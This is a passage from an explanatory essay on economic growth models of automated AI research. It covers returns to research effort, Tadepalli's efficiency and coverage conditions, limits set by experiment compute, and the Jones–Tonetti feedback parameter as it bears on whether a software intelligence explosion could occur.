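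Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether such a loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if

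r = λ/β > 1

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than is needed to produce the next doubling. When λ is 1, the same condition decides whether growth explodes after full automation in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first one takes 12 months and researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

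| Returns (r) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |

At an r of 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Software would reach its limits before then, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to model how far away those limits are. At an r of 1.07, the loop also accelerates forever in theory, but it would be hard to distinguish from steady progress in the first few years.

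Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli lists published estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, while Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They find some evidence that r is above 1, but argue that the data are weak, that the models used to estimate r are misspecified, and that targeted experiments would be more informative.

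### Acceleration before full automation

Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli shows that progress can accelerate without outside help before that point, while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. This requires two conditions:

Efficiency: λη/β > 1

Coverage: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When technology improves by 1%, AI's output per chip rises by η% and the human share of research shrinks by μ%. Each time total research effort doubles, the supply of AI labor and the speed-up ceiling must both more than double.

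Neither condition is enough alone. If AI gets more efficient but people keep the same tasks, those tasks eventually limit research. If AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks. Research capacity then can't rise above the total labor, however many tasks the AI can perform.

An explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model even though AI never reaches 100% coverage. Faster research also automates tasks faster, so the limit that the remaining human tasks place on growth can keep rising. In the earlier example, where human tasks tied growth to the number of people, machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, however fast research went.

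A rule that permanently reserved some research work for people would eventually violate the coverage condition, but perhaps not for a long time. If people had to keep doing the work that took 1% of research hours before automation, the ceiling on the pace of research would still be at least 100 times the original pace.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of research staff. Each year, software has become about 2.5 times as efficient at reaching a fixed level of performance, while staff at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates, in logarithms, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The coverage returns come from the growth of time horizons, minus the part that Tadepalli attributes to more computing power.

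| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Coverage returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the speed-up ceiling about 11-fold. The last column comes from 200,000 simulated draws, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

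The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The evidence is noisy and describes past AI development, and other equally reasonable ranges could give a quite different share.

Efficiency returns are lower than coverage returns in 80% of draws, so progress on harder tasks is weaker evidence of an explosion than it might appear. Tadepalli assumed that time horizons double every 131 days. METR's newer figure of about 3.6 months would raise the coverage returns to about 4.1 but wouldn't change the efficiency returns.

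The efficiency estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. It averages four estimates of how fast software improves, and using the lowest alone would give returns of only 0.1. Measuring effort by the sector's 23% yearly growth in research and engineering staff would give returns above 4. It is therefore hard to say whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

### Computing power for experiments

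Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments. This omission matters because the labs' past progress came from more experiments as well as more staff. Tadepalli cites a calculation in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. Counting computing as a research input lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

Even that figure assumes that better algorithms make experiments cheaper as quickly as they increase AI labor. If they did nothing for experiments, only a third of the inputs would grow through the loop, and the returns would fall to about 0.27. (Both figures treat the elasticity between experiments and labor as 1. With a lower elasticity, experiments would become an even tighter limit as AI labor grew.)

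Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This is a good reason to reject the 0.27, but it doesn't bring the returns above 0.80. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, which could delay each round of the loop, though Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. Returns above 1 remain possible because the estimate of software progress is so uncertain, but the missing experiments make an explosion less likely than Tadepalli's simulation suggests.

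### Feedback is not new

Programmers use compilers to compile the next version of the compiler, and engineers design chips with software that runs on chips. If helping to build its next version were enough to make AI a form of labor, compilers and chips would be labor too.

The history of chips suggests that the earlier loops lacked coverage. Since the early 1970s, the density of transistors has doubled more than 20 times, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace has doubled about four times. That is a return of roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, far above the threshold of 1. But denser chips did not amount to more chip researchers, because people still had to do much of the design work.

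Compilers had the same problem. If compiling and coding made up a tenth of the work of building a compiler, even a perfect compiler could speed up that work by at most 23% at a σ of 0.5. This speedup could happen only once, because the next version would have no compiling or coding work left to save.

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy as a whole, automation was already leading to new ideas, and those ideas to more automation, in the 1950s. AI would therefore be new only in the strength of this feedback loop, much as Chan and colleagues argue.

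AI research is also connected to feedback loops in chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50% chance that better AI software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for one in which it helps produce more chips. Forethought gives only qualitative reasons for these estimates, but they reflect a real difference between the loops, because making more chips would relieve the shortage of computing for experiments.

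*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback loop. Discoveries in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

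Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario takes decades to reach the same point. The difference is probably mostly due to the starting assumptions. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over software research, while Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over tasks at rates measured in the past. By contrast, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed such models and conclude that automating research alone may not produce explosive growth, but that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically.

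### How gradual automation can change growth sharply

In a feedback loop, the effect of one improvement depends on how much of it returns in the next round. Jones and Tonetti call this share Φ. When total output rises by 1%, it pays for more research and more machines, which raise output per person by Φ%. Total output then rises by another Φ%, and so on. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth in income per person is

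Φ/(1 − Φ)

percent a year. At a Φ of 0.5 this is 1%, at 0.9 it is 9%, and at 0.95 it is 19%. At 1 or above there is no steady rate, and growth explodes. A small change in the loop has little effect when Φ is low and an enormous effect when it is near 1.

Φ can rise gradually. Jones and Tonetti approximate it by dividing 0.5% + x/(1−σ) by the growth rate of total output. Here 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If x is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output grows 3% a year, Φ is close to 1, and the full model gives 0.95. If x is instead 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. If ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two and the other values were right, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3%.

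A sharp change in long-run growth may not be visible when it happens. With a Φ of 0.95, the economy is heading for 19% growth but has barely sped up by 2075. An AI lab whose returns rose from 0.95 to 1.05 would have passed the threshold, but its next doubling of efficiency would take almost as long as the previous one.

A visible acceleration does not prove an explosion either. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before comes from a period when the company could also add staff and chips. Tadepalli's conditions concern whether progress would keep accelerating if the company could add neither.

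The threshold also depends on more than the AI. If the rate at which ideas in a field get harder to find rose by 10%, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.97, and progress would no longer accelerate indefinitely, even though the AI could do the same tasks at the same cost. More chips for experiments could have the opposite effect. If we counted AI as labor only when research was past the threshold, the same agent could be labor in one field and a tool in another.
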